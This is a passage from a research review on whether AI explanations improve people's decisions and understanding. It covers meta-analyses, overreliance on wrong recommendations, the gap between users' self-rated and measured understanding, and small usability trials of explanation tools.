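where p is the share of recommendations that are correct, a is the share of correct ones she accepts, and o is overreliance. The explanations in the example raise a by 0.1 and o by 0.2, so they improve her accuracy only if the model is right more than two thirds of the time. With a model that is right about 60 applications in 100, the same behaviour would reduce her correct decisions from 68 to 66. Two researchers could thus reach opposite conclusions about an explanation that affects users in exactly the same way.

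*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) lists earlier studies in which explanations improved people's decisions. In one of them, people spotting fake hotel reviews were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with the model's help. The model alone was right 87.0% of the time, so people would have done better by accepting all of its answers. The same was true in the other studies on the list, which covered tasks from predicting loan defaults to estimating house prices.

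Researchers can avoid much of this confusion by reporting separately how often people accept correct and wrong recommendations. Even then, accepting a wrong recommendation doesn't always mean that the model misled someone. If officers working alone would approve 40% of the applicants whom the model wrongly approves, the model accounts for only part of a 50% acceptance rate. One remedy is to ask people for their own answer first, then show them the recommendation and let them revise. Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users' decisions*, describe this as a way to make people think harder, but they note warnings from several studies that any gain in accuracy may come from closer agreement with the model, including when it is wrong.

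### An experiment that did not reward blind trust

Bansal's team chose cases on which the model was about as accurate as an unaided person, so that people would gain very little by following it blindly. Workers on Mechanical Turk either labelled 50 beer reviews as positive or negative, did the same for 50 book reviews, or answered 20 logic questions from a law school admission test. The model was correct on 84% of the reviews in each set and 65% of the law questions. In pilot studies, people working alone had scored 87% on the beer reviews, 85% on the book reviews and 67% on the law questions.

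About 100 people used each version of the screen. For the reviews, participants earned 5 cents per correct answer, plus 50 cents if they scored above 90% or a dollar if they scored above 95%. Someone who simply followed the model could not earn either bonus.

One group had no help, and another saw the model's recommendation and its confidence as a percentage. The other groups also had explanations. Some saw highlighted words that supported the recommended label, and some saw words that supported each of the two labels. An "adaptive" version gave the case for both labels only when the model's confidence was low. Software chose the highlighted words in most versions, but in one version a researcher picked convincing phrases by hand. (For the law questions, people wrote all the explanations, because the researchers found no program that could do it well.)

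On the beer reviews, people averaged 82% accuracy alone and 89% with the model's recommendation and confidence score, which was also better than the model alone. When they also saw highlighted words for the recommended label, they averaged 88%. On all three tasks, people with the model's help outperformed both unaided people and the model, but no explanation improved accuracy significantly more than the recommendation and confidence score did. Phrases picked by hand didn't help significantly more than those chosen by software.

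The averages hide the pattern seen in the made-up example. For the beer reviews and law questions, explaining the recommended answer made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. For book reviews, the explanation instead improved accuracy by 5% when the model was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of the model's mistakes there were easy to spot, so participants may have learned to rely on it less.

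The confidence score was hard to improve on. The model made only one mistake on the 25 beer reviews where it was most confident, and seven on the other 25. Someone who followed the model on the first half and used her own judgement on the rest, with the same 82% accuracy as people overall, would get 24 + 0.82 × 25 = 44.5 reviews right, or 89%. The group with confidence scores also achieved 89%, though this doesn't prove that they used this strategy. Only 22% of the participants whose comments the researchers analysed said that they had used the confidence score. To improve on this result, an explanation would have to give people information about the model's mistakes that the confidence score didn't.

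The comments also suggest that few people used the explanations to check the model. Of those who had explanations, 42% said they used them, but only 5% said they did so to judge whether the model's reasoning was sound. More people (9%) mentioned using the highlighted words to read faster. Saving time could make an interface worth having, but the experiment measured only accuracy.

### Pooling 27 articles

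A single experiment with 100 people per group can easily miss a small benefit. A meta-analysis pools many experiments to estimate the average effect more precisely, but it first has to put their results on a common scale. The usual choice is the standardised mean difference:

standardised mean difference = (average of one group − average of the other) / standard deviation

In the beer task, the recommendation and confidence score raised accuracy by 7 points compared with no help. The combined standard deviation of the two groups was also about 7 points, so the standardised difference is about 1. Adding highlighted words lowered accuracy by about 1 point, and the standard deviation was between 5 and 6 points, so the standardised difference is about −0.2.

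The largest pool that directly isolates explanations is by Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (XAI stands for explainable AI). It covers 33 studies from 27 articles. The comparison with no help includes 4,589 participants, and the comparison with advice alone includes 7,706. These are the results, with positive numbers favouring explanations:

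| Advice with an explanation, compared with | Standardised mean difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| Advice alone | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| Advice alone, without studies at high risk of bias | 0.07 | −0.01 to 0.15 |
| Advice alone, feature attributions only | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
| Advice alone, example-based explanations only | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
| Advice alone, counterfactual explanations only | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |

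Most of the benefit in the first row evidently comes from the advice. An effect of 0.09 is small. If scores in both groups follow normal distributions with the same spread, a random person from the group with explanations will do better than a random person from the group with advice alone about 52.5% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. For an effect of 0.52, the figure is about 64%. In the beer task, a gain of 0.09 standard deviations would be about half a percentage point, or one more correct answer per 200 reviews.

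#### Is there an average benefit at all?

The small advantage over advice alone depends partly on weaker studies. Haag rated each study's risk of bias by looking for problems such as unclear random assignment, participants dropped from the analysis and selective reporting. The average effect was 0.05 in low-risk studies, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.28 in high-risk ones. (For the middle group, Haag reports a p-value of 0.02 and an interval that includes zero, so one of them must be wrong.) The ratings were fairly lenient, because a study could count as low-risk without an analysis plan published in advance.

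The average benefit is no longer statistically significant without the four studies that had a high risk of bias. Explanations may still have an effect, since the interval includes benefits of up to 0.15, but a large average benefit is unlikely for the kinds of explanation and task that these studies used.

An average can also hide differences between studies. In the comparison with advice alone, about half of the variation between studies was more than chance would explain. Most of this came from five unusual results, and removing them left the average almost unchanged at 0.10. Among the studies Haag summarises, one by Bauer and colleagues used an investment game, in which explanations sometimes led people to rely on wrong predictions and make worse decisions. In another, by Chiaburu and colleagues, people identified species of wild bee more accurately when they saw similar examples, especially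 for difficult images, but they also tended to trust the model blindly.

#### No clear winner among explanation types

Only feature attributions have an effect significantly above zero, but the three types do not differ significantly from one another (p = 0.49), so the table does not give designers good reason to choose attributions over the others. The intervals for examples and counterfactuals are wide enough to include the 0.11 found for attributions, as well as some harm. Haag concludes that the type of explanation has no systematic effect on performance, but the estimates are too imprecise to support that conclusion. The counterfactual group is also mixed, because it includes Anchor-style rules, which describe when an output would stay the same.

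Cau and Spano's experiment shows how a single study can differ from the average. They had 288 people decide on eight loan applications each, with no AI, with AI advice, or with advice and one of four types of explanation. Feature attributions did not improve accuracy compared with the other forms of AI help. Counterfactuals improved overall accuracy, even though people found them less understandable. The researchers link the improvement to people relying more on the model when it was right. The result might encourage a bank because the task is close to its own, but the bank would still want to know how often people accepted wrong recommendations.

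### Other ways of pooling the evidence

The earlier *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) covered nine articles. It also found that people performed better with explained AI, but it detected no effect of adding explanations to predictions. This is compatible with Haag's result, since an analysis of nine articles could easily miss an effect of 0.09.

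A larger analysis, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), compared people and AI working together with whichever of them does better alone. This is a harder test than comparing the combination with people alone. Across 106 experiments from 74 papers, the combination did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations but worse than the better of the two by 0.23 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.39). Whether the AI gave explanations made no significant difference.

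Vaccaro's team provides weaker evidence than Haag about what explanations add. Haag compared groups within the same experiment, whereas Vaccaro's team compared experiments that had explanations with others that didn't, and these may also have differed in their tasks, participants and models. Vaccaro's team suggests that researchers pay less attention to explanations and more to how people and AI divide the work. That advice may be right, but the team's comparison can't rule out that explanations help in some settings.

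A much better predictor was who did better alone. When people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46. When the AI outperformed people, the combination did worse than the AI by 0.54. One experiment they describe used the same design and an equally accurate AI for two different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
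| Classifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when the AI is wrong. This fits Chen and colleagues' point about outside knowledge, since someone who can't tell a real hotel review from a fake one will get little help from a list of the words that influenced the AI.

A newer analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, seems more favourable to explanations. It pooled 420 papers on generative AI, with AI agents doing most of the searching, reading and data extraction. People gained more from working with an AI when it gave an explanation (p = 0.002). But the gain is measured against people working without AI, so it includes the benefit of the AI's answers, and the comparison between AI with and without explanations is again across different experiments. With generative AI, an explanation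 may also help people solve the problem themselves. The researchers tested many characteristics of the experiments without correcting for the number of tests, and they treat these results as exploratory.

### Would people do better if they learned from their mistakes?

Perhaps the experiments don't give people a fair chance to learn when an explanation is a warning sign. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 analysis. In a typical study, people made about 30 decisions in a single session, without practice or feedback on which decisions were correct. Only 10 of the 74 papers gave any participants the correct answer after each case.

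Such feedback could make an explanation more useful. Suppose the loan officer keeps seeing a large positive bar for branch 7 and later finds out that several of those borrowers defaulted. She could learn to distrust the model whenever that bar appears. Without feedback, she might find the bar reassuring.

Berger's team used the same demanding comparison as the 2024 analysis, with whichever of the person or the AI did better alone:

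| Experiments in which the AI gave explanations | Standardised mean difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Without feedback (148 results) | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| With feedback (24 results) | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

The estimated difference between the two rows is 0.60, with an interval from 0 to 0.94. In experiments without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. The pattern is promising, but it is based on only 24 results with both explanations and feedback. None of the studies randomly assigned which participants received feedback, so another difference between the studies could explain the pattern. Berger and colleagues say that experiments that vary feedback directly are still needed.

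In the beer and book experiments, participants learned after every review whether they had been right. People with explanations outperformed both the model and unaided people, as Berger's team would expect, but people with a confidence score and no explanation did just as well. Feedback may therefore help people use a model without making explanations worth adding.

Feedback may also be much harder to provide outside an experiment. A bank can take years to find out whether a borrower will repay. Berger's team acknowledges that noisy or delayed feedback makes learning harder.

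### Which tools and tasks the averages cover

Haag's averages cover only classification tasks, in which people choose between set answers, and not tasks such as estimating a price. They also exclude experiments that gave explanations only after a decision, to help with the next one, and experiments in which people predicted the model's output. Explanations might therefore improve measured understanding without affecting these averages much.

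Haag's pooled analysis measures only accuracy. If explanations let officers make equally good decisions in half the time, the measured effect would be zero. It would also be zero if explanations only made it easier to justify a refusal to an applicant, which might be a bank's main reason for wanting them.

The experiments also mostly tested fixed explanations in interfaces built for a study rather than in finished products. Interactive tools might do better, but one recent test was inconclusive. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025), 104 people played blackjack with advice from a model. The model identified facts about the game, such as the total value of the player's cards, then used them to recommend a move. Some participants saw only the recommendation, and others also saw the facts. Some of this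 second group could also change the facts with sliders, to correct a misread card or see how a different total would alter the recommendation.

People agreed with the model more when they could see these intermediate facts, but their play did not become significantly more accurate. Showing the facts without sliders had a similar effect on accuracy. Each of the eight groups had only about 13 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a useful benefit. Only 23 of the 52 people who had sliders ever moved one.

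In a second study, Furby and colleagues gave explanations and sliders to 12 doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology, who each diagnosed skin conditions from ten photographs. Seven of them used the sliders. Everyone had both features, so the study can't show whether either improved their diagnoses.

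## What users say they understand and what they do understand

Many studies of explanation interfaces give users a questionnaire instead of testing them. Users rate how far they agree with each statement, usually on a scale from 1 to 5 or 1 to 7. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) measured perceived understanding with the statement "I understand how the AI made this recommendation", and trust with a similar one. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) measured satisfaction by averaging ratings of several statements, including "I enjoyed the AI agent" and "I was satisfied with the AI agent's explanations". Such an average can rise because people like the agent's manner, even if its explanations are no better.

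Researchers can also use an existing questionnaire, such as the Explanation Satisfaction Scale. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* that this scale is widely used, but that nobody has validated it psychometrically by checking that it measures what it is supposed to measure.

Ratings are attractive mainly because they take little time and money to collect. A loan officer can rate an explanation in ten seconds. To test her understanding, the bank would have to choose suitable applicants, run the model on them, balance approvals and refusals, and check that the explanations don't reveal the answers. Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge that experiments with realistic tasks take a lot of time and money. Researchers can also use the same rating statement for a heatmap, a dashboard or a chat assistant, which makes the results look comparable.

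### Rating, applying and rating again

People often overestimate how well they understand complicated things. In 2002, the psychologists Rozenblit and Keil reported that people lowered their ratings of their own knowledge after they had to explain how something works or apply what they knew. They called this overestimation the *illusion of explanatory depth*. The first studies found it for mechanical and natural systems, such as bicycles and tides, and later studies found it for social subjects such as voting. The illusion is weaker for plain facts, perhaps because someone asked for a country's capital can tell at once whether she knows it. With a mechanism, she may name the parts and mistake that for knowing how they work together.

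A feature attribution lists the parts of a prediction, so it could easily produce the same illusion. *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) tested this with an interactive table built for the study. Participants played private lenders on an invented website. A model of 100 decision trees predicted each borrower's risk of default from seven facts. The table listed 16 loan requests with their predicted risks, and used SHAP to shade each fact red if it raised the predicted risk and blue if it lowered it. Participants could sort the table, load other requests, or make up a borrower and see the prediction.

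A moderator supervised 40 participants by video call, and another 107 took part online by themselves. The study had five stages:

1. Look at predicted risks without explanations (online group only).
2. Explore the explanations for up to ten minutes.
3. Write 50 to 100 words on how the model makes its predictions.
4. Answer eight questions about what the model would predict.
5. See the model's answers and their own score.

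After each stage, participants rated their understanding from 1 to 7. The researchers had told them that 1 meant being able to name the model's inputs, 4 meant understanding which inputs matter more than others, and 7 meant understanding the effects of individual values and how they interact. These are the average ratings:

| After stage | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised group | – | 4.60 | 3.95 | 4.10 | 3.73 |
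| Online group | 4.33 | 4.75 | 4.61 | 4.63 | 3.64 |

An ordinary questionnaire would have come after stage 2, when the online group's rating had risen significantly and a tool builder could have reported that the explanations worked. By the end, the rating was lower than before the group had seen any explanations. In the online group, 72% of participants gave a lower final rating than they had after exploring the table, as did 63% of the supervised group.

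Answering the test questions didn't significantly lower the ratings in either group. The online participants lowered theirs only after seeing their results. In the supervised group, writing the explanation had already lowered the average rating. Chromik and colleagues think the supervised participants put in more effort, which fits the 9.8 minutes they spent exploring the table, compared with 3.8 minutes for the online group. So people can discover gaps in their understanding without a marked test, though users in a hurry probably won't.

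The scores were poor. Six of the questions offered five ranges of risk to choose from, and two asked for the riskiest or safest of three borrowers. Guessing would give an average of

6 × 1/5 + 2 × 1/3 ≈ 1.9

correct answers. The supervised group averaged 2.85 and the online group 2.66, about one more than guessing.

The ratings may have been slightly less inflated than this suggests. A rating of 4 meant knowing which inputs matter more, and someone who knows only that can't be expected to place a borrower in the right 20-point range. Some participants may have rated themselves correctly at first, then lowered their rating because the test was hard. The study also had no group that took the test without explanations, and the online group was already fairly confident before seeing any. The study therefore shows that people with explanations overestimated their understanding, but not how much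 the explanations contributed to the overestimate.

### What people are right about

In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023), participants' ratings of how easy an explanation was matched how well they understood the information it stated. But they also rated explanations as easy when they understood the stated information well and did badly on questions that went beyond it.

For example, a user might read Applicant A's attribution correctly and then assume that missed payments matter most for every applicant. Xuan and colleagues included a question about this kind of assumption in their test of the correcting assistant.

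The explanation itself may also be wrong. Baer and colleagues used simulated data to control how correct it was. Their 200 participants saw wavy lines that a simulated AI had put in class A or class B, depending on whether one short stretch contained an added peak or an added valley. A heatmap highlighted the stretch that supposedly mattered. It was in the right place for one group, but for the other three the researchers shifted it so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it overlapped the right stretch. After 20 practice lines with feedback, participants predicted the class of 20 more. From the most to the least accurate heatmap, the groups were right 69.0%, 62.5%, 54.4% and 52.5% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

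Participants also rated the explanations, and their ratings correlated with their accuracy only in the group with fully correct explanations. Outside an experiment, users seldom know whether an explanation is correct, so they can't tell when to trust their own sense of understanding. This result may be partly statistical, though. In the two groups with the worst explanations, nobody scored above 75% and most people were close to guessing, so their scores probably differed mostly by luck, which no rating could have predicted.

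Baer's team also asked people to describe the pattern that the AI used. Even with fully correct explanations, only 14 of 51 people named the right pattern, and some who accurately predicted what the AI would do described the wrong one. A prediction score is therefore an incomplete measure of understanding too.

Ratings can also miss an improvement in understanding. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, describes an experiment in which explanations of a model's inner workings improved measured understanding but had no significant effect on perceived understanding. A team that collected only ratings might have dropped those explanations.

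### Ratings, predictions and real decisions

A *proxy task* is an artificial task that researchers use in place of the one they care about. Asking people to predict a model's output is a proxy task if the real aim is to help them make decisions. Buçinca and colleagues tested whether results from such a task carry over to decision-making, and whether users' ratings predict how well they decide.

Two experiments used photographs of meals and a simulated AI that judged whether fat made up more than a certain percentage of the nutrients. The AI was right 75% of the time. One type of explanation showed four plates that the AI considered similar, and the other listed the main ingredients it had recognised. In the first experiment, 183 people knew each meal's fat content and predicted the AI's answer. In the second, other participants judged the fat content themselves, and 65 of them saw the AI's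 recommendations with one type of explanation in one half of the session and the other type in the other half.

| Task | Measure | Similar plates | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the AI | Average trust (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| | Share who preferred it | 62% | 38% |
| | Correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| Making the decision | Average trust (1 to 5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| | Share who preferred it | 37% | 63% |
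| | Correct decisions when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| | Correct decisions when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

In the second experiment, people trusted and preferred the ingredient lists, but they overruled the AI's mistakes more often when the explanation showed similar plates instead. Their ratings of how well they understood the recommendations didn't differ significantly between the two types of explanation. A designer who went by preference would have chosen the explanation with which people overruled fewer of the AI's mistakes.

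The gap of 15 percentage points is less dramatic than it sounds, because it amounts to about half a meal per person. Each participant saw 12 meals with each type of explanation, and the AI was wrong about a quarter of the time, so they saw roughly three wrong recommendations per type. Overall accuracy also did not differ significantly. However, the researchers repeated both experiments with an almost identical set-up and got the same main results.

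The ratings matched performance better in a cruder comparison, between people who saw explanations and people who saw only recommendations. The first group reported more trust and better understanding and also made more correct decisions (74% compared with 68%), though the second group had only 19 people.

Preferences also reversed between the two experiments, which Buçinca and colleagues suspect has to do with effort. People who have to predict the AI's decision must study the explanation, and they favour the less demanding type. People making their own decision can skip the explanation and accept the recommendation, and may see a more demanding explanation as a sign of competence. When 11 further participants thought aloud while making decisions, 8 preferred the similar plates, like the people in the prediction task. Talking may have made them pay more attention to the explanations.

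These results are a good reason not to use a prediction test to choose a decision aid. Such tests can still be useful to people who simply want to know what the model will do, as an applicant or an auditor might.

### Calibration

Confidence in a single answer is easier to check than a general feeling of understanding. Suppose ten users each predict what the loan model will do with a different applicant. Each says she is 90% sure, and six are right. If their confidence had been well calibrated, about nine would have been right, so they are overconfident by 30 percentage points. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap, because if each user really had a 90% chance of being right, six or fewer correct answers would occur only about once in 80 such groups.

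If all ten had said 60% instead, their average confidence would have matched their accuracy. But a manager still couldn't have told which four to ignore, because everyone would have sounded equally sure. Confidence can help a manager decide whom to ignore only if the people who are right are surer than the people who are wrong.

Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, checked whether they are. XRL is explainable reinforcement learning, and reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by rewarding some results of its actions. The researchers trained agents to play the video game *Ms. Pac-Man* with four different goals: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, or losing a life as fast as possible. Each of 100 participants saw explanations of an agent's behaviour, picked its goal from the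 four and stated their confidence. Guessing would succeed 25% of the time. The table gives the share of correct answers at each level of confidence, with the number of answers in brackets:

| Explanation | Very unconfident | Unconfident | Neutral | Confident | Very confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation | 80.0% (5) | 31.2% (32) | 48.9% (92) | 55.9% (213) | 60.3% (58) |
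| Forecast of its rewards | 56.2% (16) | 30.6% (72) | 32.6% (132) | 36.9% (149) | 35.5% (31) |
| Description of its next action | 55.6% (9) | 28.6% (42) | 28.7% (129) | 29.7% (172) | 20.8% (48) |
| Saliency map | 21.4% (14) | 16.9% (83) | 25.2% (115) | 23.8% (143) | 24.4% (45) |

With saliency maps, people were confident or very confident in 188 of 400 answers, but those answers were no more accurate than guessing. With descriptions of the next action, the very confident answers were the least accurate.

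The videos were the exception, in that accuracy rose with each step in confidence, apart from five very unconfident answers, four of which were right. Overall accuracy was also by far the highest with videos, at 53.0%, though people who were very confident were still wrong two times in five. People may find it easier to judge their own answers when they can watch the agent chase a ghost than when they have to infer its goal from coloured patches.

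After answering questions about each type of explanation, participants rated how well it had helped them understand the agent's goal. The videos averaged 3.56 out of 5 and the descriptions of the next action 3.50, although accuracy with the descriptions was only 28.7%. Towers and colleagues found no correlation between these ratings and accuracy. But each person answered only four questions per type, which makes individual accuracy scores unreliable and would weaken any correlation. The survey also had no attention checks, and some participants said they were confused about what to do.

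### A study with ratings only

Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, tested whether a language model can make explanation charts easier to understand. They showed 128 people seven charts and pictures made with methods such as SHAP, LIME and saliency maps, each with and without a text by GPT-5.6 Sol, in random order. After each one, participants rated two statements from 1 to 5, one about understanding how the model works and one about trusting its prediction.

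Average perceived understanding rose from 3.61 to 3.96 with the texts, and average trust rose from 3.76 to 4.01. Both increases were highly significant, and perceived understanding rose for all seven charts. Results were similar in an earlier sample of 63 people, who read texts written by GPT-4o.

The study did not test participants' understanding. Nobody had to predict an output, interpret a chart or find an error. Truss and colleagues acknowledge this, and write that the texts may have helped people understand or may have created an "illusion" of understanding. The results would look the same in either case, and also if GPT-5.6 Sol had misread a chart and described it clearly but wrongly.

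The experiment therefore doesn't show that the texts improved measured understanding or that the rise in trust was justified. People whose perceived understanding rose more also tended to gain more trust, but that added trust was misplaced if they didn't actually understand more.

The content of the texts is another reason for caution. The researchers had instructed the language model to include any relevant accuracy improvements and to end with how the explanation helps real users. In one text, about a heatmap for finding faulty circuit boards, participants read that such heatmaps had helped inspectors raise their detection of defects from 82.0% to 93.0%. This is a reason to trust the tool, but it doesn't explain how the model works. Perceived understanding rose more for this heatmap than for any other chart. The researchers point out that people had also found it hard to understand without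 the text, which may be the real reason for the larger rise.

One or two scored questions per chart would have made the study much more informative. For a chart of how temperature affects bicycle rentals, for example, participants could have said whether the model predicts more rentals at 10 degrees or at 20.

### What ratings are good for

The benefit of an explanation tool depends on how many people use it as well as how much it helps each user. Suppose a bank with 100 loan officers can choose between two tools. The first improves an officer's predictions of the model by 10 percentage points, and 80 officers use it. The second improves them by 25 points, but it is so tiresome that only 20 officers use it. Across the bank, the average gain is 0.8 × 10 = 8 points with the first tool and 0.2 × 25 = 5 points with the second. In a test that required everyone to use the tools, the second would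 score higher, even though the bank would gain more from the first.

Ratings might reveal this problem in advance. Buçinca and colleagues think trust and preference may predict whether people intend to pay attention to an AI and its explanations, and they recommend using ratings alongside performance measures. This is reasonable, but no study in this section tracked whether people who rated a tool highly went on to use it. Most of the analysts who tried the interactive model card said they would use such a card daily, but this shows only what they intended. Trust that leads people to open a tool can also make them rely on it too much, a risk already noted for chat assistants.

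A higher rating isn't always better, either. In Chromik's study, the lowest ratings came at the end, when participants had just learned how much they had got wrong. In Furby and colleagues' blackjack and dermatology studies, people who used the sliders gave lower scores to several statements, including those about understanding the explanations and not finding inconsistencies. The sliders may have exposed real problems, or people who were already confused may have been more likely to use them. A designer who kept the version with the highest ratings might remove a feature that corrects users' misunderstandings.

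Designers could collect both measures from the same person. Chromik and colleagues suggest building a procedure like theirs into the interface, so that users explain the model, predict some outputs and see their results. Most participants in both groups agreed that the procedure had helped them judge their own understanding. The bank would also learn which officers were confident but wrong. Suppose two officers each get two of eight predictions right, but one rates her understanding 6 out of 7 and the other admits she is lost. The confident officer needs help more urgently because she is less likely to check before she advises Applicant B.

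## Interviews, small trials and tools in use

People who build explanation tools tend to evaluate them with a few users and seldom run large experiments. They show the users the tool, ask them to think aloud while working through some tasks, and finish with a questionnaire or an interview. These trials are cheap, and for many finished tools they are the only evidence available.

### Trials with a handful of users

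The trial of explAIner, the workbench for neural networks, consisted of nine sessions of about an hour each. In each session, a member of the design team introduced the tool, set the tasks and helped the participant when needed. Five participants were developers, and four were PhD students who had never built a neural network.

In the sessions, many participants disliked the diagram of the network, and the most common request was for a simpler version. Many also wanted to merge two of the tool's screens. The designers didn't score participants' conclusions about the networks, so the results don't show whether anyone misread a heatmap. Participants also had one of the designers beside them, which a user at work wouldn't have.

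RuleMatrix, which imitates a model with a list of rules, had a stricter trial. Nine people had a 15-minute tutorial and five minutes of practice, then answered questions about a network that predicts diabetes. They got 120 of 126 answers right, including all 18 in which they had to say what the network would predict for a patient. Those who chose the wrong description of a rule did so because they had mixed up "29 < x" and "x < 29" in the answer options.

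The RuleMatrix study shows that people can read the display after a short lesson. No participant used a plain printed list of the same rules, so the study doesn't show that people would do better with RuleMatrix than with a list. The rules also stayed on the screen, so participants could predict the network's output by finding the rule that matched the patient. That method fails wherever the rules give a different prediction from the network.

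A little arithmetic shows what nine people can and can't reveal. If a confusing control trips up a share p of all users, the chance that at least one of n participants runs into it is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With nine participants, the chance that at least one is affected by a problem is 96% if it affects 30% of users, but only 37% if it affects 5%. Small trials are therefore likely to find common problems but often miss rare ones.

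Small trials are also poor at measuring a tool's benefit. Suppose a bank gives a dashboard to ten loan officers and nothing to another ten, then tests how well they all predict the loan model's decisions. If officers' scores have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the 95% interval for the difference between the groups extends about 14 points in each direction, so the bank could easily miss a real gain of 10 points. The trials of explAIner and RuleMatrix had no group without the tool.

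### Success without a right answer

In *Explaining AI Without Code*, Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues (2026) added explanations to DashAI, a program that lets people train models without programming, and tested them with ten novices and ten experts. Participants used SHAP, partial dependence plots and permutation importance, a method that shuffles one input's values among the cases and measures how much worse the model performs. Success rates on the explanation tasks ranged from 80% to 100%.

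However, participants were counted as successful if they got the explanation onto the screen and interpreted it aloud, and the paper doesn't mention any check that the interpretation was right. Someone who misread a chart would have passed. The success rates therefore measure whether people can operate the software, but not whether they understand the model.

Participants in the trial also completed the Explanation Satisfaction Scale. Their median rating was 5 out of 5 for the statement that the explanations show how accurate the model is, although none of the three methods is designed to show accuracy. Participants may have been thinking of the model's results, which they had seen on another screen, or they may have misunderstood what the charts were for.

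Abarca and colleagues conclude that the explanations improved people's confidence in the model and their sense that they could predict it. But every participant had explanations, and the paper reports no ratings from before they saw them, so there is nothing to compare the later ratings with. Novices tended to be more satisfied than experts, though the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.082).

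*From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (2021) describes interviews with ten machine-learning practitioners who used a new explanation tool on a practical task. The researchers wanted to know which of the tool's formats people preferred, but participants often used all of them and asked to be able to switch. Most answered the questions successfully, yet they struggled with background concepts such as prior probabilities (how common each answer is before the model processes the case). The paper argues that every tool of this kind needs a good tutorial, even for experienced users.

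### How many papers test their claims with people

Many papers on explanation methods don't include even a small trial. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) searched a large research database and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. The titles or abstracts of 253 suggested a test with people. After reading those papers, the researchers counted 128 that had carried one out, or 0.7% of the 18,254.

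The true share is probably considerably higher, because the search was narrow. It matched words such as "user" or "human" followed closely by words such as "test", "evaluation" or "interview", but not "study", so it would miss a paper whose abstract mentions only a "user study", as the DashAI paper's does. The total also includes any paper that uses the vocabulary of explainable AI, even if it proposes no method that needs testing.

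Suh and colleagues reply that even if their count were ten times too low, the share would be only 7%. But they also cite two surveys that found higher shares. In a survey by Nauta and colleagues of 300 papers from leading conferences, one in five evaluated its method with users. In the other, on explanations for reinforcement learning, 8 of 25 papers did. The share evidently depends on which papers one counts, but even in the survey with the highest share, most papers did not test their methods with users.

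Some of the 128 tests were also weak. Thirteen papers didn't report how many people took part. Many compared the method with an obviously worse explanation containing grammatical or logical errors, or simply asked participants whether they found the method explainable, which measures perceived understanding at best.

### Data scientists with two common tools

Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, watched 11 intended users of explanation tools work with them. All were in data-science roles at a large technology company. Six used charts from a generalized additive model, the kind of model that Gamut displays, and five used SHAP with a model made of decision trees. Each received a printed tutorial and a working file with the data, the trained model and the tool already set up.

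The data came from the 1994 US census, and the models predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. Kaur's team had first interviewed six other data scientists about problems they met in their work, then built similar problems into the exercise:

| Problem | What the researchers did or asked | Noticed by |
|---|---|---|
| Missing values | Changed the age of 10% of high earners to 38, the average | 4 of 11 |
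| Duplicate categories | Gave federal employees three different labels with the same meaning | 1 of 11 |
| Redundant inputs | Included education twice, in different forms | 3 of 11 |
| Arbitrary groups | Replaced weekly working hours with four broad bands | 3 of 11 |
| Old data | Asked whether a model trained on 1994 data would work well today | 10 of 11 |
| Too few cases | Asked how to improve the model from explanations of 20 mistakes | 8 of 11 |

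People did best on the last two, which they could answer largely from general experience. For the 20 mistakes, the right response was to doubt that so few cases were enough. The other four were faults in the data, and participants succeeded on these only 11 times out of 44. The scoring was lenient, since any sign of confusion or suspicion counted. The questions also directed people to the relevant input, for example by asking how age related to income, whereas a data scientist at work would have to think of that question herself.

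The model had learned from the altered data that people aged 38 earn more, and the charts of age accurately showed a peak there. One participant wrote of the peak, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Another ran tests on the data and took the results as confirmation, but the tests used the same altered data, so they showed the same pattern. On average, participants rated their confidence in their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

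Everyone in the exercise used a tool, so the results can't show whether the tools helped those who noticed the problems. A simple count of people at each age would also have shown an odd peak at 38.

#### What the charts meant to them

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists, who saw the same kinds of charts but couldn't explore the data or model themselves. About half saw charts on which the researchers had rearranged the names of the inputs, so that the least important input appeared most important and vice versa.

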